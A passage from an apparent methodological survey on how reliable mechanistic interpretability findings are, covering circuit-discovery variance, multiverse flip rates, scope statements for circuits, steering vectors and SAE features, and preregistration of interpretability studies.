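Better methods can remove some of this noise. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how EAP weights its gradients, and their circuits overlapped at least as much across resampled prompts as those found with the original weighting. Rewording the prompts was a harder problem. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, patching the same circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt and singular verbs on another. An engineer who wants to use a circuit to control a model therefore needs to know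 which templates the researchers tried.

Méloux and colleagues found the reverse, with more overlap after paraphrasing (0.799) than after resampling. However, they left subject-verb agreement out of the paraphrasing test, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

### A grid of 15,840 specifications

Most of these experiments change one or two choices at a time. Psychologists have a method for changing many together, called multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) defines it broadly as testing one hypothesis under every justifiable combination of data processing and statistical method. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small after preregistering the plan. The analysis crossed seven choices, and every option came from a published implementation.

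| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, the quantity used to score edges | 7 |
| Type of ablation | 7 |
| Source of corrupted prompts | 4 (for the five ablations that use them) |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

This gives 18,480 specifications. One discovery objective crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which Mahale did not fix because the library was part of what the study tested. Of the remaining 15,840 specifications, 8,279 yielded no circuit that met the threshold, and 7,561 produced a claim.

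A fixed program translated each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. In the main version, the statement gives the part of the model where most of the circuit lies (early, middle or late layers) and the circuit's size class (sparse, moderate or distributed), so there are nine possible statements. Mahale avoided using a language model for this step because its variability would have mixed with that of the circuits.

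The *flip rate* $F$ is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, lead to different statements. If $N$ specifications produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. Of the 90 ordered pairs, $5 \times 4 + 3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 28$ agree, so the flip rate is $1 - 28/90 \approx 0.69$. The most common statement has a share of $\pi^* = 0.5$.

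Mahale's *filability* rule uses this largest share. Evidence is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

At a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of specifications must lead to the same statement, so the example fails. If the ten specifications had split 8 and 2, the evidence would pass with a flip rate of 0.36. Two auditors who chose different specifications at random would then disagree more than a third of the time, which may be more than a regulator expects from evidence that has passed.

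For the real grid, the flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). The maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", had a share of 41.1%, far below the 80% needed at the loosest tolerance Mahale considered. The second most common, "late layers, sparse", had 28.5%. The median Jaccard overlap between pairs of circuits was 4%.

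| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All specifications | 73.2% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Same ablation | 70.1% |
| Same discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Same threshold | 70.7% |
| Same source of corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Same prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Same seed | 73.1% |
| Size removed from the statement | 57.3% |
| Size removed from the statement, and circuits of equal size | 27.1% |

Standardising any one choice would not solve the problem. The choice of metric has the largest effect, and part of that effect is legitimate. Of the four metrics, one measures sufficiency and another, comprehensiveness, measures necessity. Two analysts who each use a different one of these are estimating different quantities, so both may be right.

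### How much of the disagreement is about size

Mahale's claim that the two most common statements contradict each other is too strong, even though one places the behaviour in early layers and the other in late ones. The published counts imply that at least 2,692 of the 3,107 "early, distributed" statements come from circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges, while the "late, sparse" statements come from much smaller circuits. A small circuit near the output could be part of a large one that lies mostly in earlier layers, and both descriptions would then be correct.

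Differences in circuit size also lower the overlap figure. About 18% of all pairs consist of a 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit, whose Jaccard index can't exceed 0.1% even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

The 27.1% avoids this problem, but it is pulled down by circuits with 5,000 edges or more, which touch so much of the model that they all lead to the same statement. A third of all the claims come from 10-edge circuits, and the smallest circuits were right on only about 51% of examples, so many analysts would have rejected them. For the 2,377 circuits with 20 to 2,000 edges, Mahale's counts give a flip rate of about 46% between circuits of equal size. This is probably the most useful figure for an auditor because it excludes both extremes.

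Several controls show that the discovered circuits carry information about the model. Their mean Jaccard overlap was 14%, about 45 times the overlap expected from random circuits of the median size. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones had a flip rate of 27.5% and the random ones 42.3%. Over the whole grid, random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 67.7% and seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, but this was another effect of size.

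Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for theirs. Pairs of circuits agreed 60% of the time on which examples they got right, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, barely above chance. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits do not share one mechanism. The evidence is weaker for the smallest circuits, since circuits that can't do the task have little function to share. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and one threshold per model, and nearly all their circuits retained at least 80% of the model's accuracy. The two results are compatible if circuits that work well under one method are interchangeable, but many circuits in a grid that mixes methods and includes poor circuits are not.

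The number of discarded specifications varied widely by metric. Only 13 of 3,960 specifications failed to produce a circuit under comprehensiveness, compared with 3,083 under sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. A different threshold rule could have changed the flip rate. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before the main run and reports it in full.

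Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible methods, such as optimal ablation. This doesn't follow, since adding a method that mostly led to the most common statement would lower the rate. The flip rate depends on which options are in the grid, so an analyst can change it by adding near-duplicates of one option. *IPMAN* reports a similar dispute over multiverse analyses in the social sciences, where scholars tend to prefer using them to study the specifications, rather than treating the spread of results as an estimate in its own right. For interpretability, the table of what each choice changes is likewise more informative than the 73.2% flip rate.

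The filability rule also favors vague statements. If a program translated every circuit into "the model uses several layers", the largest share would be 100%. Mahale requires the program to be public, so a reviewer can notice this, but sets no minimum for how informative a statement must be.

All of this concerns one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a smaller version of the grid for Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

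### Which circuit, and how to break ties

Even with the method and data fixed, "the circuit" can refer to different objects. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs written in Lean, a proof-checking language. They extracted three kinds of circuit:

- a *core circuit*, a compact set of components that preserves the correct prediction when the others are ablated
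- an *extended support graph*, which also keeps the components that carry information to and from that core
- a *fixed-loss pruning graph*, the smallest set they tested that keeps the model's error within a stated budget

A reader who sees only the word "circuit" cannot tell whether a missing component was irrelevant to the task or belonged to a type the researchers never included.

Sheng and Fu then compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were fixed at zero. They ranked the attention heads in each model by how many selected connections passed through them, took the top ten from each, and got an average Jaccard index of 0.666 on examples that both models solved. Most of this overlap came from how the software broke ties, although an index this high would usually count as good evidence that the two models use many of the same heads. Many heads had equal scores, and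 the software took tied heads in numerical order, which favoured the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, with no change to the circuits or the scores.

A separate analysis without ties gave 0.006, about what chance would produce. Such low agreement is unsurprising, because head 3 in one trained network need not correspond to head 3 in another. The tie-breaking rule, which few authors would think to report, had created nearly all of the apparent agreement.

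Other results were more stable. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from three different checkpoints, and ranked them by the share of components in their circuits. The ranking for the core circuit stayed the same when they repeated the extraction. The ranking for the two larger graphs stayed the same whether they treated a head's queries and keys (the two sets of numbers it compares to decide where to attend) as one component or two. Changing the error budget from 0.04 to 0.08 did change the ranking. A stable ranking by size does not show that each extraction found the same components.

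Sheng and Fu recommend that authors report:

1. which kind of circuit they extracted
2. the extraction rule and pruning threshold
3. the scoring and tie-breaking rules
4. the random baseline
5. whether queries and keys are separate components
6. the level at which they compare circuits, such as heads or connections
7. any control tests that limit the interpretation

The list takes almost no effort to fill in, but it only discloses the choices. A reader would learn that the software broke ties in numerical order, but not that this raised the overlap from 0.028 to 0.666. Someone has to run the comparison again to measure that effect.

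### Stability in the algorithm

A claim about what the components do may still hold when the list of components changes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the indirect-object circuit in Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. The roles of individual heads changed during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, yet the model continued to perform the task.

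To see whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each of its three steps passed through the expected kinds of head. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed steady through training, and the pattern was similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. There were some differences. For example, the circuit in Pythia-160m had no duplicate token heads.

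This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse the three-step account in another model, but it doesn't rebut Mahale, because Tigges and colleagues applied the same analysis to different models, while Mahale varied the analysis on a fixed model. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether each model fitted an algorithm that Wang and colleagues had already described, so they could have missed a second algorithm that fitted equally well. They studied one family of models on simple tasks, and they expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

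Making a claim vaguer doesn't always make it more stable. "Mostly in the late layers" is much less specific than a list of edges, but it still changed often in Mahale's grid. The stable claims in Tigges and colleagues' study were about function, and the researchers tested each step with its own intervention. A record should therefore list "the model finds the repeated name and suppresses it" and "heads 7.3 and 8.6 do this" as separate claims, each with its own evidence of stability.

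### Choices to list and choices to vary

A record should list every choice that someone would need to know to reproduce the circuit. Which of these choices the researchers should vary depends on the claim. If a choice is part of what the claim means, changing it produces a different claim, so the researchers should fix it and give their reasons. If the claim doesn't mention a choice, readers will assume that it makes no difference, so the researchers should vary it to check.

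| Choice | What to list | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Formula and reason for using it | Other metrics for the same quantity. A metric for a different quantity needs its own claim |
| Ablation | Replacement values and corrupted prompts | Other types, unless the claim names one |
| Discovery method | Software version, scoring rule, averaging rule, kind of circuit | At least one different method |
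| Threshold | Rule and resulting number of edges | Several sizes, with results for each size |
| Prompts | Templates, number of prompts, seed | New samples and new wording |
| Comparison between circuits | Heads or edges, tie-breaking rule, random baseline | Order of tied components |

How much testing a claim needs also depends on how detailed it is. Changing the seed barely changed Mahale's statements about layers and size, whereas Méloux and colleagues found that resampling the prompts changed many individual edges. Researchers who name particular edges should resample the prompts, while those who name only a region of the model can probably use the computing time to test other metrics and ablations.

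Few teams would have enough compute to run Mahale's whole grid on a large model. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 hours of GPU time for their extractions, and their largest model had only 1.4 billion parameters. But some choices take little compute to vary, because researchers can apply new metrics and thresholds to edge scores they already have. Each discovery run in Mahale's grid served twelve specifications in this way. *CIRCUS* (2026) introduces a similar method that prunes one set of scores under many configurations and records how often each edge survives. The edges that survive every time form a consensus circuit, and the method adds 5.5% overhead. It varies only the pruning choices, so an edge that survives every configuration could still depend on the type of ablation or the wording of the prompts.

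The entry should also give the number of specifications the researchers tried, how many crashed, how many found no circuit, and how these failures were distributed across the options. Without those counts, a reader of Mahale's results would not know that one metric supplied more than half of the claims.

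## Stating where a finding holds

The entry for the indirect-object circuit accurately limits its claim to GPT-2 small and sentences from 15 templates. But an engineer with another model or other sentences still can't tell whether anyone has tested the circuit on them. Varying the analysis on a fixed model and task doesn't answer this either. A finding's *scope* is the set of models, inputs and conditions for which researchers claim it holds. A useful scope field separates the cases where the finding held when tested, the cases where it failed, and the cases they did not test.

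Papers usually report only the cases where a finding held, so readers have to guess about the others. Joshi and colleagues list this among the common gaps between claim and evidence. Such papers imply that a mechanism works beyond the tested prompts, but their evidence covers only those prompts.

| Dimension | If tested, state | If untested, state | If it fails, state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Exact weights, by release and file hash | Fine-tuned or compressed copies | Checkpoints at which the effect disappears |
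| Model family and size | Each model, with its own score | Sizes and families readers are likely to assume | Models that do the task another way |
| Training seed | Number of separately trained copies | That only one copy exists, if so | Share of copies without the component |
| Prompts | Templates, word order, length | Variations expected in real use | The smallest change that breaks the finding |
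| Language | Each language, with its own score | Other languages the model handles | Languages where the components or their signals differ |
| Task | Exact task and metric | Closely related tasks | Related tasks that need other components |
| Dictionary or basis | Type, size, layer, training data and seed of the SAE | Other sizes and seeds | Dictionaries with no matching feature |

Nobody can list everything they did not test, so the third column should list the untested cases where a reader would most likely assume the finding holds. "Untested" can only mean that the people who wrote the record know of no test, so the field also needs a date.

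### When two models have the same component

To say that a finding holds in a second model, researchers need some way to match components between the two. Head numbers are no help, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components can correspond:

- **Functional:** they do the same job.
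- **Developmental:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Positional:** they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relational:** they interact with other components in the same way, as induction heads do with previous token heads.
- **Configurational:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function. The others can strengthen the case, and a record should list the ones its authors checked.

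Trott tried two of them, the developmental and the positional, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. Trott scored a head on a sentence by averaging the share of attention that each token after the first gives to the token just before it.

Trott tested nine random seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. Trott ran them on sentences from ten English stories and tracked the highest-scoring head in each model. Its score began to rise after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, and this timing varied little between seeds or model sizes. The layer where the head formed varied much more. In the smallest model, it was layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

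Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier, and their best head scored higher. The higher score may partly be due to larger models having more heads, since the highest score in a larger group tends to be higher. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions. The results therefore support a claim about attention patterns and timing in small Pythia models, but not one about function. A record that included a layer number in the general claim would be wrong for some of the seeds.

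### Changed prompts and languages

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the model fixed and changed the prompts. In one variant they added a sentence that repeats the correct name ("Mary was happy"), as Wang and colleagues had done, and in another they repeated the name once more. They used 200 prompts of each kind. The three-step procedure should fail on both variants, because it drops the repeated name and now both names repeat.

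| Mentions of the correct name | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model performs worse on the new prompts, but the circuit performs almost as well as before because the test ablates every path outside it. In the original circuit, the second "John" is the only name with a path into the duplicate token heads. Ablation therefore removes the information that makes the task hard, namely that "Mary" also repeats. An engineer who looked only at the circuit's accuracy would conclude that the circuit still works well.

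Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These used the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original edges, plus 10 or 20 more from the extra mentions of the name, and their faithfulness was 0.77 and 0.79. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the list of heads but generous for the circuit as an explanation, since three extra words made the original version unfaithful and the three-step procedure doesn't determine which name to choose when both repeat. The researchers partly explain the model's choice by head 2.2, which favours whichever name came first. A record should state separate scopes for the heads, the edges and the procedure.

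A logit difference of 2.1 on a single prompt implies a preference of about 89% for the correct name. Nainani and colleagues describe this as how often the model still prefers the correct name when that name occurs twice, but the figure is not a share of prompts. Wang and colleagues did count prompts, and their error rate on similar sentences was 23.4%, so the model preferred the correct name in only 76.6% of them.

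A newer method, used in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), can compare circuits prompt by prompt. It traces which earlier components cause each attention head to attend where it does, and through which directions in the activations. The paper calls the content of these directions signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for indirect-object prompts fell cleanly into two groups, depending on which of the two names came first. Name mover head 9.9 was part of both groups but received very different signals in each. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by template wording instead.

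Wang and colleagues' circuit averages over both name orders, so it may combine two ways of solving the task. Given the Pythia result, researchers who know which prompt changes matter in one model can't assume that the same changes matter in another.

Franco and colleagues also ran the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese on mGPT, a multilingual model. The languages shared components, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language. Circuits differed less between related languages (circuit differences correlated with syntax differences at 0.83), although four languages give only six pairs to compare. "Holds in Spanish" could therefore be true of a list of heads but not of a direction that an engineer wants to steer. At least in the comparison of prompt formats, the researchers traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, so those results are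 little evidence about its mistakes.

### Steering vectors on new prompts

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) describes steering vectors built for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each vector was the average difference between the activations for the answer that shows the target behaviour and the one that does not. The researchers added each vector at several strengths and measured the slope of the logit difference between the two answers as strength increased. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

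In several datasets, steering vectors moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way, even on the kind of prompt used to build the vectors. Some of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labeled A or B, although the researchers had balanced the labels. A steering vector's record should therefore give both its average effect and the share of inputs it moves the wrong way.

The new prompts added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Across datasets, the rank correlation between the effect on the original prompts and on the changed ones was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. The 0.891 means that the datasets kept roughly the same order by size of effect. It doesn't measure how much of the effect survived, and it would be 1 if every effect had shrunk by half. Effects were weaker on average under the changed prompts, particularly in Qwen. Vectors also tended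 to transfer less well when the unsteered model behaved differently under the original and changed prompts. That relationship was weak, but it is inconvenient because people mostly want steering for behaviour that the model does not already show.

Both models are several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) investigates the causes of unreliability and finds two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable a vector will be. One is how closely the individual activation differences point in the same direction as their average. The other is how clearly the activations for the two kinds of answer separate. Researchers can compute both from data they already have, so a record could include them with almost no extra work. Because these properties only predict reliability, an engineer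 would still want to test the vector on the prompts the system will receive.

### Features and their dictionaries

An SAE feature also depends on the SAE it comes from. The researcher chooses the size of the SAE's *dictionary*, which is its full set of features. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of eight sizes on the same layer of GPT-2 small and compared the directions of their features. They counted two features as a match if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was above 0.7.

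Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no match in the smallest, which has 768 features. One of the unmatched features responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding unmatched features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction of the activations, so these features carry information that the smaller SAE had missed. Features can also disappear as SAEs get larger. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has separate features for "blue" and "square", while a larger one has "blue square" and no feature for blue alone. An engineer who swaps in a larger SAE may therefore not find the feature named in the record.

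Dictionaries of the same size matched much better, at 94%. All these counts depend on the threshold, which the researchers lowered to 0.4 for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

Changing only the random seed can also change the features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, propose pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, and reporting the average:

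$$\text{MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\big|\cos(a_i,b_j)\big|.$$

Here $M$ is a pairing, $n$ the number of pairs, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ the directions of the features. On Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active units, scored 0.80 on average. The rarest features scored 0.514 and the most frequent 0.964, so findings about rare features most need checking with a second seed.

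In the largest test so far, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, varying only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, with about 8% of features still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so checking whether features reappear across runs reveals a problem that description scores miss.

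The two studies disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs, which use a penalty to encourage sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2, where only 0.3% of features in a standard SAE were unstable, though its reconstruction was worse. The studies differ in model, amount of training and measure of consistency, and any of these could explain the conflict. For now, knowing the type of SAE can't replace training a few more copies to check whether a feature recurs. A record can report the result as "found in 4 of 5 SAEs", which is short and tells readers more about the feature than an average over the dictionary.

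A feature that fails this test may still be part of a real structure. The unstable features in different runs covered much the same region of activation space, but each SAE divided it differently. In that case, researchers can make their claim about the region (a subspace of several dimensions) instead of the single direction. Removing unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions on average, but one of those features could still matter for a rare behaviour.

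### Transportability

Medicine and the social sciences have long asked whether a result from one group of people applies to another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) study when researchers may transfer a causal effect from an experiment to a new population they can only observe. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines the effect as *transportable* if researchers can compute it uniquely from the original experiment and observations of both populations, given a diagram of where the populations differ.

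In the simplest case, the two populations differ only in their mix of ages. If $z$ is age and a star marks the new population, the effect of treatment $x$ on outcome $y$ is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).$$

To estimate an effect in a population with a different mix of ages, one weights the effect at each age by that age's share of the new population. The same method works for prompts. Suppose a steering vector succeeds on 90% of short prompts and 50% of long ones, and 80% of the test prompts were short. The overall success rate is 82%. A company where 30% of prompts are short should expect $0.3 \times 90\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 62\%$. The company can calculate this only if the record gives separate results for short and long prompts.

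The calculation assumes that the vector works equally well on prompts of the same length in both places, so one has to know why the populations differ before relying on it. For example, if the company's prompts are long only because software adds a standard footer to each, length may not indicate difficulty there, and reweighting by length would make the estimate worse.

Applying a finding to a different model is harder than applying it to a different mix of prompts, because the mechanism itself may differ and no reweighting can correct for that. Drawing a reliable diagram of the differences between two language models also seems very hard. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether transportability criteria can predict, before researchers edit a model, which prompts the edit will work on. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over doctors here, because they can simply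 repeat the experiment if they have the new model's weights.

### Two scope statements

This statement about the indirect-object circuit claims too much:

> GPT-2 identifies indirect objects with this circuit, and the mechanism generalises across prompts and models.

"GPT-2" could mean any of several model sizes, and Wang and colleagues analysed one of them in detail. "The mechanism" could mean the heads, the edges or the procedure, and these have different scopes. No result could contradict "generalises across prompts and models", because it doesn't specify which prompts or models.

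A better version would be:

The finding holds in the released weights of GPT-2 small, where these 26 heads retain 87% of the average logit difference on English sentences from 15 templates. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, other heads carry out similar steps. The finding fails when the sentence mentions the correct name again. The same heads are involved, but the circuit as specified no longer matches the model (faithfulness is 1.29 with one extra mention and 2.59 with two). We know of no tests on fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 small, on other languages in this model, or on ordinary prose, and retrained copies have been examined only informally. The dictionary field does not apply because the units are attention heads.

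For the largest current models, the entry will usually be "untested". Even the 2026 studies by Franco, Gerasimov and their colleagues used small open models from 2024 or earlier.

### When to check again

Fine-tuning changes the weights that a finding describes, so it should always trigger a recheck, even if the model seems to behave as before. A test of the model's answers would have missed the change in Pythia-160M's head 4.6, which stopped being a name mover while the model kept performing the task.

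| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new checkpoint | The main intervention and its null baseline, on the recorded prompts |
| Compression of the weights to lower precision | The same intervention on a smaller sample |
| New system prompt, language or group of users | The intervention on a sample of the new prompts, with results by type |
| New SAE | The search for a matching feature, then the intervention on it |
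| Replacement by a different model | The whole analysis, with the old finding as a hypothesis |

If the model has changed but the SAE has not, researchers should first check how well the SAE reconstructs the new activations, since it learned its features from the old model's activations.

The record should also state in advance which results would count as a failure. For a circuit, this requires both an upper and a lower limit on faithfulness. With only a lower limit of 0.8, the indirect-object circuit would have passed on both new kinds of prompt, and its score was highest on the kind where it matched the model worst.

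## Registering predictions before the experiment

A limit on faithfulness only constrains researchers who set it before they see the score. Someone who has already seen a score of 1.29 can choose 1.3 as the limit. Hypotheses also need to be fixed in advance, because an analyst who can choose among 144 heads, four metrics and several sets of prompts will nearly always find some pattern, and can then present it as the original hypothesis. SAEs offer far more choices, because their dictionaries contain thousands of features, some of which will look important by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that measuring each feature's causal effect doesn't solve this, because the number of tests is just as large.

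Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, distinguish two forms of the problem. In *fishing*, a researcher keeps the hypothesis and varies the experiment. Someone convinced that head 9.9 handles negation might try one metric after another until one supports the hypothesis. In *HARKing* (hypothesizing after the results are known), the researcher changes the hypothesis to fit the results of the experiment. They might ablate every head, find that 9.9 matters most for negation, and write that they had predicted this. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) notes that hindsight bias can lead people to do this unintentionally.

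### Preregistration and registered reports

To *preregister* a study, researchers write down their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results, and deposit the plan on a site that time-stamps it, such as the Open Science Framework. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for doing this in natural language processing (NLP). The practice was common in medicine and psychology, but they found only four papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP papers, that mentioned it.

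On a typical form, researchers state whether any data exist yet, what their hypothesis is, how they will measure the outcome, which analyses they will run, which observations they will exclude, and how much data they will collect. Setting the amount of data in advance prevents them from continuing to collect it until the result looks right. They may depart from the plan if they report the change and the reason for it.

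A *registered report* goes further by splitting peer review into two stages. Reviewers first judge the plan, and if they accept it, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan or explain their deviations. Negative results then have the same chance of publication as positive ones, and reviewers can catch a design flaw before the researchers run the experiment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also note that a preregistered plan may leave gaps that let researchers make choices later, and that a dishonest researcher can register several plans or "preregister" a finished study.

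Machine learning already has a similar safeguard, the test set, which researchers are supposed to use only once. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that this is not enough, because researchers can still choose an easy version of the question. In their example, a model is close to 100% accurate at predicting whether a social media post gets at least ten reposts, mainly because few posts do. When the task is to predict the number of reposts, the model explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result as a success and drop the second.

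Hofman and colleagues propose registering twice, once before training the model and again before opening the test set. Before the first registration, researchers may check the data for missing values and odd codes, but may not look at how the features relate to the outcome. In a circuit study, they could likewise read the prompts and check that the model can do the task, but not patch anything. They would register the metric and type of ablation, find a circuit, then register that exact circuit and its predicted faithfulness before testing it on new prompts. Hofman and colleagues had machine-learning researchers try their template, and several might have produced biased estimates without it.

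### Exploratory and confirmatory results

The main objection is that much interpretability work has no hypothesis to register, because researchers examine a model to see what is there. In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, one speaker asks how the researchers behind a well-known study of a multilingual model could have foreseen which patterns would be interesting. An example from interpretability is the backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues found only because ablating the name movers did *not* have the effect they expected.

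The usual reply is to label results instead of restricting research. A result is *confirmatory* if the researchers fixed the test before seeing the data it uses, and *exploratory* otherwise. If Wang and colleagues had registered the prediction that performance would collapse, the record would contain a failed confirmatory test and an exploratory finding of eight more heads. The finding would be just as interesting, and a later team would know that the finding still needed testing on new data. Each result needs its own label because most papers contain both kinds. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), for example, lists its prespecified and post hoc analyses separately, and counts an analysis as prespecified only if both the estimand and the decision rule were fixed beforehand.

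If reviewers come to treat the label "confirmatory" as a sign of quality, supervisors will steer students towards safe hypotheses. Negative results are also harder to establish than positive ones, because one successful setting shows that a method *can* work, but nobody can try every setting to show that it never does. This is less of a problem in a record, where researchers only have to report that a stated prediction failed under a stated specification.

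Søgaard and colleagues end by recommending preregistration only where a false positive could do serious harm, as in medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they argue, errors do little harm because NLP researchers share their work openly and correct mistakes quickly. Reserving preregistration for high-stakes uses suits interpretability well, since a company that relies on a finding to approve a model's release should want a confirmatory test, while a laboratory looking for ideas doesn't need one. The argument about quick correction is less convincing, because corrections to interpretability findings often end up in forum comments that later users never see.

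### Time stamps and models that anyone can run

In a clinical trial, a time stamp from before patients enroll is strong evidence that the prediction came first, because the data do not exist yet. It is weaker evidence for a study of GPT-2 small, which has been public since 2019, because a researcher could run the whole experiment before registering the prediction. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that studies using language models register hypotheses about a model that has not been released yet. Interpretability researchers could do the same, but only for claims about function. For example, they could predict that the next model in a family will contain heads that copy names, but not that head 9.9 will be one of them.

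It also matters who holds the time stamp. Many teams freeze their plan with a *hash*, a short code computed from a file so that any edit to the file changes the code. A hash shows that the plan is the one the team froze, but it shows *when* they froze it only if someone outside the team received the hash at the time. *Before the Word* (2026), a study of how small models represent names, states that its plan was frozen in an internal document, not registered externally. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) publishes its frozen plans, predictions and tolerances, except for ten files withheld for now, so outsiders can't yet compare those ten with the results.

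### Predict, intervene, validate

Researchers who work with small networks can solve the problem of old data by training new models. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds a three-stage procedure on this, called Predict-Intervene-Validate, and tests it on Elman networks. These are simple recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single list of hidden values $h$:

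$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(W h_t + u_{x_t}),$$

where $x_t$ is the current symbol, $u_{x_t}$ its vector and $W$ a fixed table of weights. The proposed mechanism consists of "input-invariant dimensions", hidden values that the next symbol does not disturb.

| Stage | What the researcher does | Bugaud's result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Fixes a test for the mechanism before generating the test data, then applies it blind | AUROC of 0.97 on 300 fresh networks |
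| Intervene | Edits weights or holds hidden values fixed, with controls | 393 of 393 edits broke the mechanism |
| Validate | Checks the *claim* in unfamiliar conditions without adjusting any settings | 160 of 160 successes at 12.5 times the original scale |

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups. A value of 0.97 means that, given one network from each group, the test ranks the two correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Bugaud had also registered the cut-off. At that cut-off, 97.8% of the networks the test flagged were correct, and it flagged 92.0% of those it should have.

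Bugaud rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds registered in advance. The rejection count may be the most useful number, because it shows that the thresholds were hard to pass. Without registration, a paper could have presented the two that passed as the only hypotheses tried.

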